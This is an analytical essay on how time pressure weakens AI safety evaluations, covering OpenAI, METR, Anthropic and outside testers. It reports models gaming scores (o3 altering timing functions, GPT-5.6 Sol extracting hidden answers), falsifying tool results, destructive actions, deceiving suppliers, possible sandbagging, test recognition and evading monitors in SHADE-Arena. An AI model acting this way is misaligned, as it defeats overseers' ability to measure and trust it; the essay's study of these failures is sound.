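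Salman and Turhan's *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing* reports two experiments with 87 graduate students on whether people notice when time pressure makes their work worse. Time pressure did not change how well the students thought they had performed, according to Salman's thesis. If that holds more widely, a tester's confidence is poor evidence that a rushed test was good enough. A team could then test less effectively under time pressure but feel just as sure of its result, which could lead to false assurance.

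### The time-pressure multiplier in HEART

Risk analysts sometimes quantify the harm that haste does. The nuclear, rail, aviation and other industries use the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) to estimate how often people will make mistakes. An analyst first assigns a task to one of nine general types, each with its own basic probability of error. The analyst then chooses from a list of conditions that make errors more likely, such as unfamiliarity with the task, and judges how far each one applies.

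Every condition has a maximum multiplier. For a single condition, the calculation is:

probability of error = basic probability × [(M − 1) × p + 1]

M is the maximum multiplier, and p is how strongly the condition applies, from 0 to 1. For time pressure, M is about 11. If people normally get a task wrong 1% of the time and the analyst judges that time pressure applies at 40% of its full strength, the estimate becomes 1% × (10 × 0.4 + 1), or 5%. At full strength it would be 11%. The maximum multiplier is about 1.4 for boredom and about 17 for unfamiliarity with a task.

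Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked these numbers against some 25,000 papers and online sources. They accepted only studies that reported usable error rates, had at least ten people in each experimental condition and used participants who resembled the working population. Only 180 papers passed, an average of fewer than five for each of the 38 conditions in HEART at the time, and they were not evenly spread. Bell and Williams found one relevant study from the previous 30 years on the effect of having an unnecessary extra person in a team.

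They kept the multiplier for time pressure, but they kept any multiplier that new evidence supported or that they found no evidence against, so this confirms the figure less strongly than it might seem to. To set each maximum, they looked at how the data clustered and used expert judgement to estimate the worst case. They are confident that the conditions matter and about which ones matter more, but they accept that the sizes of their effects are uncertain. Williams also created HEART, and his company helped pay for the review.

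The American nuclear regulator uses another method, SPAR-H, which also treats available time as an influence on error. SPAR-H is based partly on HEART, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

The figure of 11 is therefore a rough upper limit for mistakes in a task, and is unsuitable for estimating how much worse a rushed AI evaluation will be. It is not directly related to the number of defects a tester misses. The testing experiments found nothing close to an elevenfold deterioration, although none put testers under the extreme time pressure that a worst-case figure has to cover.

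### From student testers to teams that evaluate AI

Professional testers of advanced AI models know far more about their subject than the Oulu students knew about testing. Expertise often reduces the harm from haste. Time pressure harms the play of chess grandmasters less than that of weaker players, and in one accounting experiment pressure improved the work of knowledgeable participants but worsened everyone else's. The evidence on confirmation bias is mixed. Teasley and colleagues found that more expert testers relied less on confirming tests. Calikli and Bener found that experience made no difference, but that researchers were less biased than developers, testers or analysts. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose evaluation teams include many researchers.

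The difficulty of the work may cancel this advantage. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), which analysed 1,270 papers from many fields, lists the hypotheses that time pressure harms experienced workers less and that it does more harm on complex tasks, and says both need more evidence in software. AI evaluation involves both experienced workers and complex tasks. It is not the well-structured, straightforward work for which Mäntylä and colleagues recommended moderate pressure.

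The loss of quantity probably applies best to AI evaluation, and may even be larger there. The students made up for lost time by writing faster. An evaluation team can only partly do the same, because it spends much of its time waiting while a model attempts long tasks. More computing power would shorten the wait, but outside testers often work under a cap on their use of the model.

The findings on confirmation bias are harder to apply to AI evaluations, because an AI model has no specification that lists its dangerous abilities. If a team expects a model to be incapable of an attack, a single plain request is the equivalent of a confirming test, and thorough elicitation is the equivalent of a disconfirming one. Thorough elicitation is slow and has no natural end, so it is an obvious thing to cut before a deadline. The experiments make this worry reasonable, but they don't measure the effect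 in AI evaluations, because their sessions lasted hours at most and an evaluation may take weeks.

The students in these experiments also had different motives from an AI developer's staff. Those at Oulu lost nothing if MusicFone had a fault, and those at Aalto were competing for at most a few per cent of their course marks. An AI developer's staff may be testing a product that their employer has already arranged to launch, and a bad result means more work, a delay and an argument with colleagues.

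## Testing in days or weeks: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had to test GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, after the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for finding out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by teaching someone to build a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter said the launch date made some of the safety team feel pressed to hurry, according to a July 2024 Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests took a week.

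OpenAI did not dispute that the testing was done in a week. A representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to work that way again. He had expected the time pressure, and in the weeks before the launch the team did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

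OpenAI also had a fallback plan, which bears on whether the tests were blind in Rae and Alexander's sense, meaning that they could not change the decision. In April the representative and OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could then have responded to a bad result by launching a somewhat worse model on schedule, so it would have had less reason to explain the result away.

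However, the plan could not make a week of tests more sensitive. Employees also expected the model to pass, which is one of the conditions that Rae and Alexander associate with blindness. The company's own representative admitted the haste, but harm is not well documented, since the Post's sources named no dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

### From six months to days

The complaints were wider a year later, when the Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that staff and groups who assess OpenAI's models had recently been given just days to do so. It cited eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, adds that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts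 those few days with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from someone then testing OpenAI's models.

The contrast probably exaggerates the change, because a tester's time with a model is only part of the testing. OpenAI released o3 that same month, and says in the model's system card that it ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate versions, then again on the versions it meant to launch. A tester who had the model for a few days may have seen only the end of a longer process. But automation works best for questions that somebody has already thought to ask, and is much less useful for the slow probing in which a tester notices something odd and follows it up.

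METR, an outside research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had a similar experience. It got access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

### METR's fifteen days with o3

METR had somewhat longer to test o3, which reasons at length before it answers and can use tools, such as a web browser, as it reasons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" level in any of the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. METR independently tested how much o3 could do by itself.

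METR's evaluation of o3 took 15 days, according to OpenAI's summary of METR's report. METR tested earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI shared some context and a subset of its internal results. METR apparently had to judge o3 by its outputs. According to the summary, nothing in those outputs suggested sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model), but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. Detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning.

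METR measured o3's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, at about an hour and a half. This was longer than for any other public model and above METR's projections from past trends. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. METR sensibly scored successful cheating as zero, but testers learn little from a run with cheating about whether the model could have done the work honestly.

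METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it cautioned that outsiders who test a model after training can give only "limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances might require tests during development, tests for sandbagging, and an allowance for known gaps in elicitation. A longer evaluation could have narrowed the elicitation gap, but it would not have let METR see the model's reasoning or earlier stages of training. These limits on access probably weakened the result at least as much as the short testing time did.

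METR had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview. It measured no abilities beyond those of the best public models, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. METR acknowledged this limitation in both cases, so false assurance would arise only if someone later repeated the conclusion without the caveat. In its account, OpenAI describes no dangerous ability in o3 that METR missed.

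### What elicitation involves

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it could have done. Closing it takes several kinds of work.

Testers usually start by changing the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a typical example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The model's score rose from 80.8% to 81.4% when the prompt told it to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, write its own tests first and look for root causes. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from luck in a single run. Anthropic ran the set 25 times for its main score, which comes to 12,500 attempts with one prompt. Comparing ten prompts with the same care would take 125,000 attempts.

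The model also needs tools. For its hacking tests, OpenAI gave o3 a version of Linux with common attack software installed and a way to run commands on it. Engineers have to set up such an environment and check that everything in it works.

The scaffold can also matter far more than the wording of a prompt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error that lets an attacker write into memory. At first it exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who had taken the first result as proof that the model lacked this ability would have been badly wrong. Newer models also depend on the scaffold, though less dramatically.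 Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% on a set of command-line tasks with a widely used scaffold and at 64.7% with OpenAI's own.

Improving a scaffold is slow because nobody knows in advance what is limiting the model's performance. An engineer reads the records of failed attempts, guesses at a cause (perhaps the model forgets what it tried an hour earlier), changes the software and runs the tests again. If each attempt takes several hours, a team with 15 days can repeat this process only a limited number of times.

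Repeating attempts takes less thought but more computing power. OpenAI ran o3 on each of its hacking puzzles 16 times and counted a puzzle as solved if o3 would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. On that measure, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level puzzles.

The last kind of work, fine-tuning, means training the model further. Developers often use it to make a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI tested o3 on planning a biological attack, the versions it meant to launch consistently refused the operational planning questions, while the helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category. A tester with only the launch version would have learned that it refuses these questions, but not how well the model could answer them without its safeguards. Fine-tuning can also teach a skill directly, if somebody collects suitable examples. Barnett and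 Thiergart point out that nobody can do this for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

These steps also interfere with one another. A new scaffold may need a different prompt, and a fine-tuned model may use its tools differently, so each change makes some earlier attempts out of date. A rushed team will be tempted to settle on a reasonable set-up early and spend its remaining days running it. The large number of attempts looks thorough in a report, but they all share the weaknesses of that early set-up.

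### How much a run of failures can rule out

Suppose that a model can carry out some dangerous task in 10% of single attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who tries ten times will therefore see only failures about one time in three, even though the model can do the task and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

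The same formula can be run backwards. If a model fails every one of n attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, since at that rate ten failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts lower the limit to 3%. The rule of 3/N used for the Boeing battery approximates this calculation and works well when N is large. Lowering the limit this far takes ten times as many attempts, which for tasks that run for hours can mean more than a week of testing instead of a day.

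OpenAI tested whether o3 could break into a simulated online shop. It ran 30 attempts in each configuration, and no model succeeded without being given part of the solution. Thirty failures allow a true success rate of up to 9.5%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 12 times would succeed about 70% of the time. A rate near that limit is unlikely, because OpenAI also recorded how far each attempt got, and the models did not get very far without hints. This partial progress is better evidence here than the count of failures. In a second, simpler scenario, OpenAI's smaller model, o4-mini, reached every milestone unaided and failed only at the final step, so 16 failures there are less reassuring than 16 failures by a model that never got started.

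These limits apply only to the set-up that produced the failures. If GPT-4 Turbo had failed at a buffer overflow a hundred times with its original scaffold, the calculation would have put its success rate below 3%, even though a better scaffold was enough for it to succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell when testers have elicited everything the model can do. OpenAI also describes its own results as a lower bound. If the argument is right, any conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability is partly a judgement. Barnett and Thiergart do allow a more modest claim, that people will not use a model for a particular attack. To show this, testers need not find everything the model can do, as long as they are better at eliciting its abilities than any likely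 attacker.

Rushed testing especially weakens this more modest claim. A determined attacker can work on a model for as long as it stays available, and can use any scaffolds that other people build in that time. A team with two weeks may start out more skilled and may have a helpful-only version that the attacker lacks, but its advantage shrinks after release.

### Missed techniques and a better scaffold

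In October 2024, when Anthropic announced a new version of its safety policy, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out standard techniques that might have improved its models' performance slightly. Its examples were chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers run the model several times and keep the best result. Anthropic said the omissions posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough from the thresholds for concern.

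That defence is sound as long as the model scores far below the threshold. If a model scores 10% and the threshold is 80%, asking for its reasoning will not lift it over. But a developer's margin shrinks as its models improve, so forgetting to ask can change the result a year later.

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, an ability that would require further safeguards. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could simply rule this out, but the model had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding.

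However, Anthropic reported that an experimental scaffold achieved over twice the performance of its standard one in one automated evaluation involving kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Some of the surveyed employees also thought that a powerful enough scaffold would already bring Opus 4.6 close to the threshold, and Anthropic agreed that this was plausible.

The doubled score on one task shows that the standard scaffold left much of this model's ability unmeasured, though it does not mean that the model could do twice as much of a researcher's job, which also involves planning over weeks and working with other people. Anthropic's staff found this out because they tried a second scaffold, even though they were so short of time that they had Opus 4.6 help debug its own evaluations. If they had stopped at the standard scaffold, the lower score would have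 looked like a complete result. There is also no particular reason to think that the experimental scaffold was the best possible.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Days after releasing o3, OpenAI had a different kind of failure, which became obvious almost at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

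OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the update came to be released. The company's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process.

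OpenAI weighed the good numbers against its testers' unease and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was misleading about sycophancy. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with, so greater sycophancy could easily raise the score. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company was therefore checking the model with much the same kind of evidence that had helped make it sycophantic, and a longer A/B test would most likely have produced the same result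 with more statistical confidence.

A vague feeling is a weak reason to stop a launch when the measurements are good, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But OpenAI staff could have made the hunch testable in days at most by asking the uneasy testers for examples, writing a few dozen prompts that invite flattery, and comparing the old model with the new one.

OpenAI does not mention a shortage of time in its account, so haste is at best an inference. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training, which suggests that it routinely worked quickly but does not prove that it rushed this update. OpenAI's explanation is that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks. Afterwards it added sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, planned an optional early trial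 for some updates, and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

### Outside testers since o3

METR's access improved after o3. It received GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two other changes. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish that the measurements were not misleading. OpenAI has since said that it has given outside testers early versions, selected results and models with fewer safeguards, and has let several organisations read a model's reasoning directly.

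In June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. It still could not get a reliable measurement. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Everything depended on how METR scored such attempts:

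| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR regards none of these figures as robust. The scoring rule had mattered little for o3, where cheating affected about 1% of attempts. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside check that relies on the developer's figures is less independent than it looks, and METR is open about this.

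METR took some comfort from the misbehaviour. The model cheated and hid things fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported this, so METR thought the company would probably catch worse tendencies too. A later model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no traditional test before release, however long, could show whether it had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

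METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios in July 2026 that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies cooperate voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Money is also a problem. EquiStamp, a testing company run by Chris Canal, has been asked for a harder hacking test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

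Some evaluators now want outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tested o3 for deception, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. Earlier access would also give testers more time, since they could build their tools and scaffolds on an unfinished model and use the last weeks to run them on the final one.

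## Claude Opus 4.6 and the repair of its own evaluation software

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff, under time pressure, used the model "extensively" to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. The model worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets a model edit files and run commands.

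Anthropic itself warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software built to measure its abilities. The company thought this risk was small for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was developing mitigations but did not describe any.

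The haste is documented. Anthropic also left out 3 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public set of hacking tests, because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". But the passage does not say how long the schedule was or which evaluations the model repaired, and nobody has reported a wrong score as a result. It is unclear how much confidence the tests could support.

### Clean results from tests the model helped to repair

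Critics called Anthropic's reasoning circular, since it trusted the model to work on its own tests partly because those tests had found nothing wrong with it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model like this has dangerous goals, and that the tests would expose such goals 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance to about 0.4%. But if a model with dangerous goals could always make the tests come out clean, the chance would stay at 2%. Anthropic would then be relying entirely on its view that its training methods rarely produce such models.

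Opus 4.6 probably could not have corrupted all the evidence about its goals, because older models carried out several of the checks. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 conducted and scored about 2,400 simulated investigations, which were the largest single source of evidence. Opus 4.5 also monitored a sample of the new model's work inside the company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. However, Opus 4.6 may have repaired some of the software that the older models used.

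Models from one family may also share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to the tests of a later Anthropic model, arguing that related evaluators may agree because they share assumptions. It claims that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

Other evidence was more independent. Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and employees who used the model sent in hundreds of observations. One audit used OpenAI and Google models as graders alongside Claude, and Opus 4.6 did about as well as any model audited.

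Anthropic also tested for a similar kind of sabotage by asking models to write a classifier for use inside the company, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged it, while the older Opus 4.1 did 0.8% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived, but the test is still more relevant here than a general test of good behaviour.

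A model could best corrupt its own tests by acting rarely, when nobody was likely to notice. Anthropic tested for this ability with an evaluation called Subversion Strategy, but found Opus 4.6 "clearly under-elicited" on it, enough to undermine confidence in the result. It had no replacement ready. Anthropic acknowledged this gap, but it concerns the ability that matters most when a model works on its own tests.

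The passage on time pressure leaves out a better argument, that Opus 4.6 was not very good at hiding sabotage. In the SHADE-Arena test, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task during a long, ordinary job without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46% when the monitor could not. This argument does not depend on the model's motives, but it does require somebody to check the work. Anthropic's monitor of internal use covered only about 10% of the model's actions, so it would probably not have read any given harmful edit.

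### Errors without bad intent

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern the model's goals, so they don't rule out honest mistakes. Opus 4.6 made many. When it thought a process it had started was broken, it shut down all of the user's processes on the system. In another case it destroyed a user's existing code changes. On difficult tasks it sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Employees also said it missed the implications of changes that tests did not cover, which is a serious weakness when repairing test software.

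Later models can make similar mistakes. According to the jc-aiwiki.pages.dev page *Claude Mythos Preview*, that model ended every evaluation job on the system when asked to end one, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

A less obvious mistake could begin with a grading program that crashes whenever an answer is very long. An engineer with a deadline asks the model to stop the crashes, and the model changes the program to give any such answer a zero and move on. The evaluation now runs to the end, but it counts the longest and perhaps best attempts as failures, so it understates the model's ability even though nobody intended to hide it. The engineer sees that the crashes have stopped and accepts the change.

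Anthropic looked for faults of this kind by using Claude to compare results across its evaluations of autonomous work, and found problems with grading, validation and the format of submissions. Anthropic argued that these did not affect its overall picture, because it ran every evaluation 30 times and usually reported the best score. Reporting the best score protects well against random faults, since one unaffected success is enough, but it does not help if the grader rejects every answer of a certain kind.

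The scores are somewhat reassuring because Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds in these evaluations. If a fault was hiding some of its abilities, the model still passed those thresholds. The results most open to doubt are those where it fell short. For example, when Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler, a program that translates code, for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the complex tests, against a threshold of 90%.

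Comparing the model's repairs with perfect ones would also be unfair, because without its help the same staff would have faced the same deadline with more broken software, and tired engineers make mistakes too. By comparing results, Claude also caught Opus 4.6 using forbidden shortcuts in a programming task, a problem that staff had found in the previous model only by reading transcripts themselves. Experiments can measure how often AI-written tests are wrong.

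A fairly easy safeguard would be to run an older model with known scores through the repaired software. If its scores fell, the repair probably broke something. This check would not reveal a fault that affects only the new model, such as a length limit that older models never reach.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic could no longer use test scores to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do all of an entry-level researcher's job, a capability that would have required further safeguards. A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would have been enough to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and Opus 4.5 had already scored slightly above 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff.

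The survey asked whether the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher, and repeated this figure in its summary of the autonomy results. The original answers appear only in the detailed account of the survey.

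It was reasonable to check inconsistent answers, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the 11 people who gave the reassuring answer. Some of them might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before the loss of Columbia, when they asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe rather than that it was safe. Anthropic's follow-up also put some pressure on the five, since a colleague was asking them to reconsider an answer that could have complicated a model launch. Asking all 16 again, with a clearer definition, would have been fairer and taken little time.

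The 50% cut-off is a separate weakness. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, the result would still have been none out of 16, even though their answers would have been alarming and would not have justified a rule-out. Anthropic also did not set in advance how many positive answers would prevent a rule-out, though it said it would expect many from a model that had crossed the threshold.

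Other evidence from the survey, and from a separate review of internal use, is more persuasive than the vote. On average, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 152%, with individual estimates from 30% to 700%. They also described weaknesses that an entry-level researcher might not have, including difficulty revising plans and keeping track of large codebases. The review of internal use found that the model failed a significant number of real tasks that new researchers would have found straightforward.

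Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. The required security measures were already in place, so a wrong answer from the survey would have done less harm than if the safeguards had depended on it. However, Anthropic published the report on 10 February, after the launch, so outsiders could not examine the argument before customers had the model.

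### Days of outside testing

The UK's AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instance of sabotage. It warned that the tests covered a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

AISI also found that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising a test. It correctly identified which of two conversations was an evaluation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. Testers who rely on such mentions will therefore often miss that the model has recognised a test.

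Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often talked about being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. These would have taken significant time, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. A less careful tester could easily have reported the preliminary results as a pass. Apollo and Anthropic agreed to state that Apollo's work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

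The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week for its biological tests and one week for its cybersecurity tests. The cybersecurity tests found several previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so a week was enough to show that the model had a serious ability, though it would have been much harder to show in that time that the model lacked one. Anthropic gives no results from the biological tests.

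Andon Labs saw the most troubling behaviour in a test meant mainly to measure how much money the model could make running a simulated vending-machine business. Opus 4.6 tried to fix prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and told a customer it would send a refund, then decided not to. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, which may partly explain this. Even so, the model showed some willingness to deceive that AISI's narrower test was not designed to find.

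Going by Anthropic's account, none of these testers examined the evaluation code that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. AISI and Andon Labs ran their own tests, so their evidence is more independent, but neither could establish whether Anthropic's own scores were right.

### Disclosure and later system cards

Some critics thought that replacing failed test thresholds with a staff survey broke the spirit of Anthropic's earlier commitments, and one said that the original policy would probably have required a pause in development. Others defended the company, saying it had studied this model in more ways than any earlier one and had published the weaknesses itself. Without the system card, outsiders would not have known that five people had first given a different answer, or that the model had worked on its own tests. If disclosure brings only criticism, other companies will have a reason to disclose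 less. At least one of the harsher critics still agreed with releasing the model.

Disclosure lets readers lower their confidence in the tests, though it does not make the tests more accurate. Readers who see only a summary giving the figure of none out of 16 would not know to make that adjustment.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, has no separate section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, so it is unclear whether staff stopped using models to repair their own tests or whether the company built the mitigations it had promised. The time pressure apparently continued. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review its alignment report on Opus 4.7 in April, the model reportedly commented that the evaluation had taken place under real time pressure.

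Some of the testing changed. The Opus 4.8 card includes a test of whether the model can deliberately take an action very rarely, the kind of ability Anthropic could not measure properly in Opus 4.6. It also gives five examples of how the model fell short of human researchers, which readers can judge more easily than a vote. In some of these, the model fabricated things or skipped easy checks, faults that would also matter if it were repairing an evaluation.

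Anthropic also changed its policy so that it may examine less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that level are already in place. It then relies less on an uncertain judgment that the model is below the threshold and more on evidence that the safeguards work.

In July 2026, Anthropic said it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. By September, it was reporting "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents weaken the assumption about training that Anthropic relied on when it let Opus 4.6 work on its own tests, though they do not prove that any model had dangerous goals of its own.

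## Experiments on tests, grades and safety arguments written by AI

Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 left mistakes in the evaluation software it repaired. But researchers have measured how well AI models do similar checking work, mostly in experiments where the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The evidence is strongest for software tests and grading, and weakest for safety arguments, because experts may not agree on the right answer.

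### Tests that lock in a bug

A software test runs code on some input and compares the result with an expected value. A programmer takes the expected value from what the code is supposed to do, but an AI model that sees only the code may take it from what the code does. If the code is wrong, the test will then be wrong too.

Suppose that the software for a capability evaluation should count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A programmer types "all" instead of "any", so the software demands five successes out of five. A model that reads this code might write the following test:

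```
def solved(attempts):
    return all(attempts)      # the bug: this should be any(attempts)

def test_two_successes():
    assert solved([True, True, False, False, False]) == False
```

The test passes, and the evaluation keeps understating what models can do. If an engineer later corrects "all" to "any", the test fails and the correction seems to have broken something, so an engineer in a hurry may well undo it.

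Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often AI-written tests treat a fault as correct behaviour. They planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison, in or near the code altered by 145 past changes to the open-source libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the faulty code and up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. Finally, they ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

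| Result of the AI-written test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it locks in the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests required faulty behaviour 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed a fault. In SciPy, for example, one planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser. This caused an error when a function was called with its default settings, and Haiku wrote a test that passed only if the error occurred.

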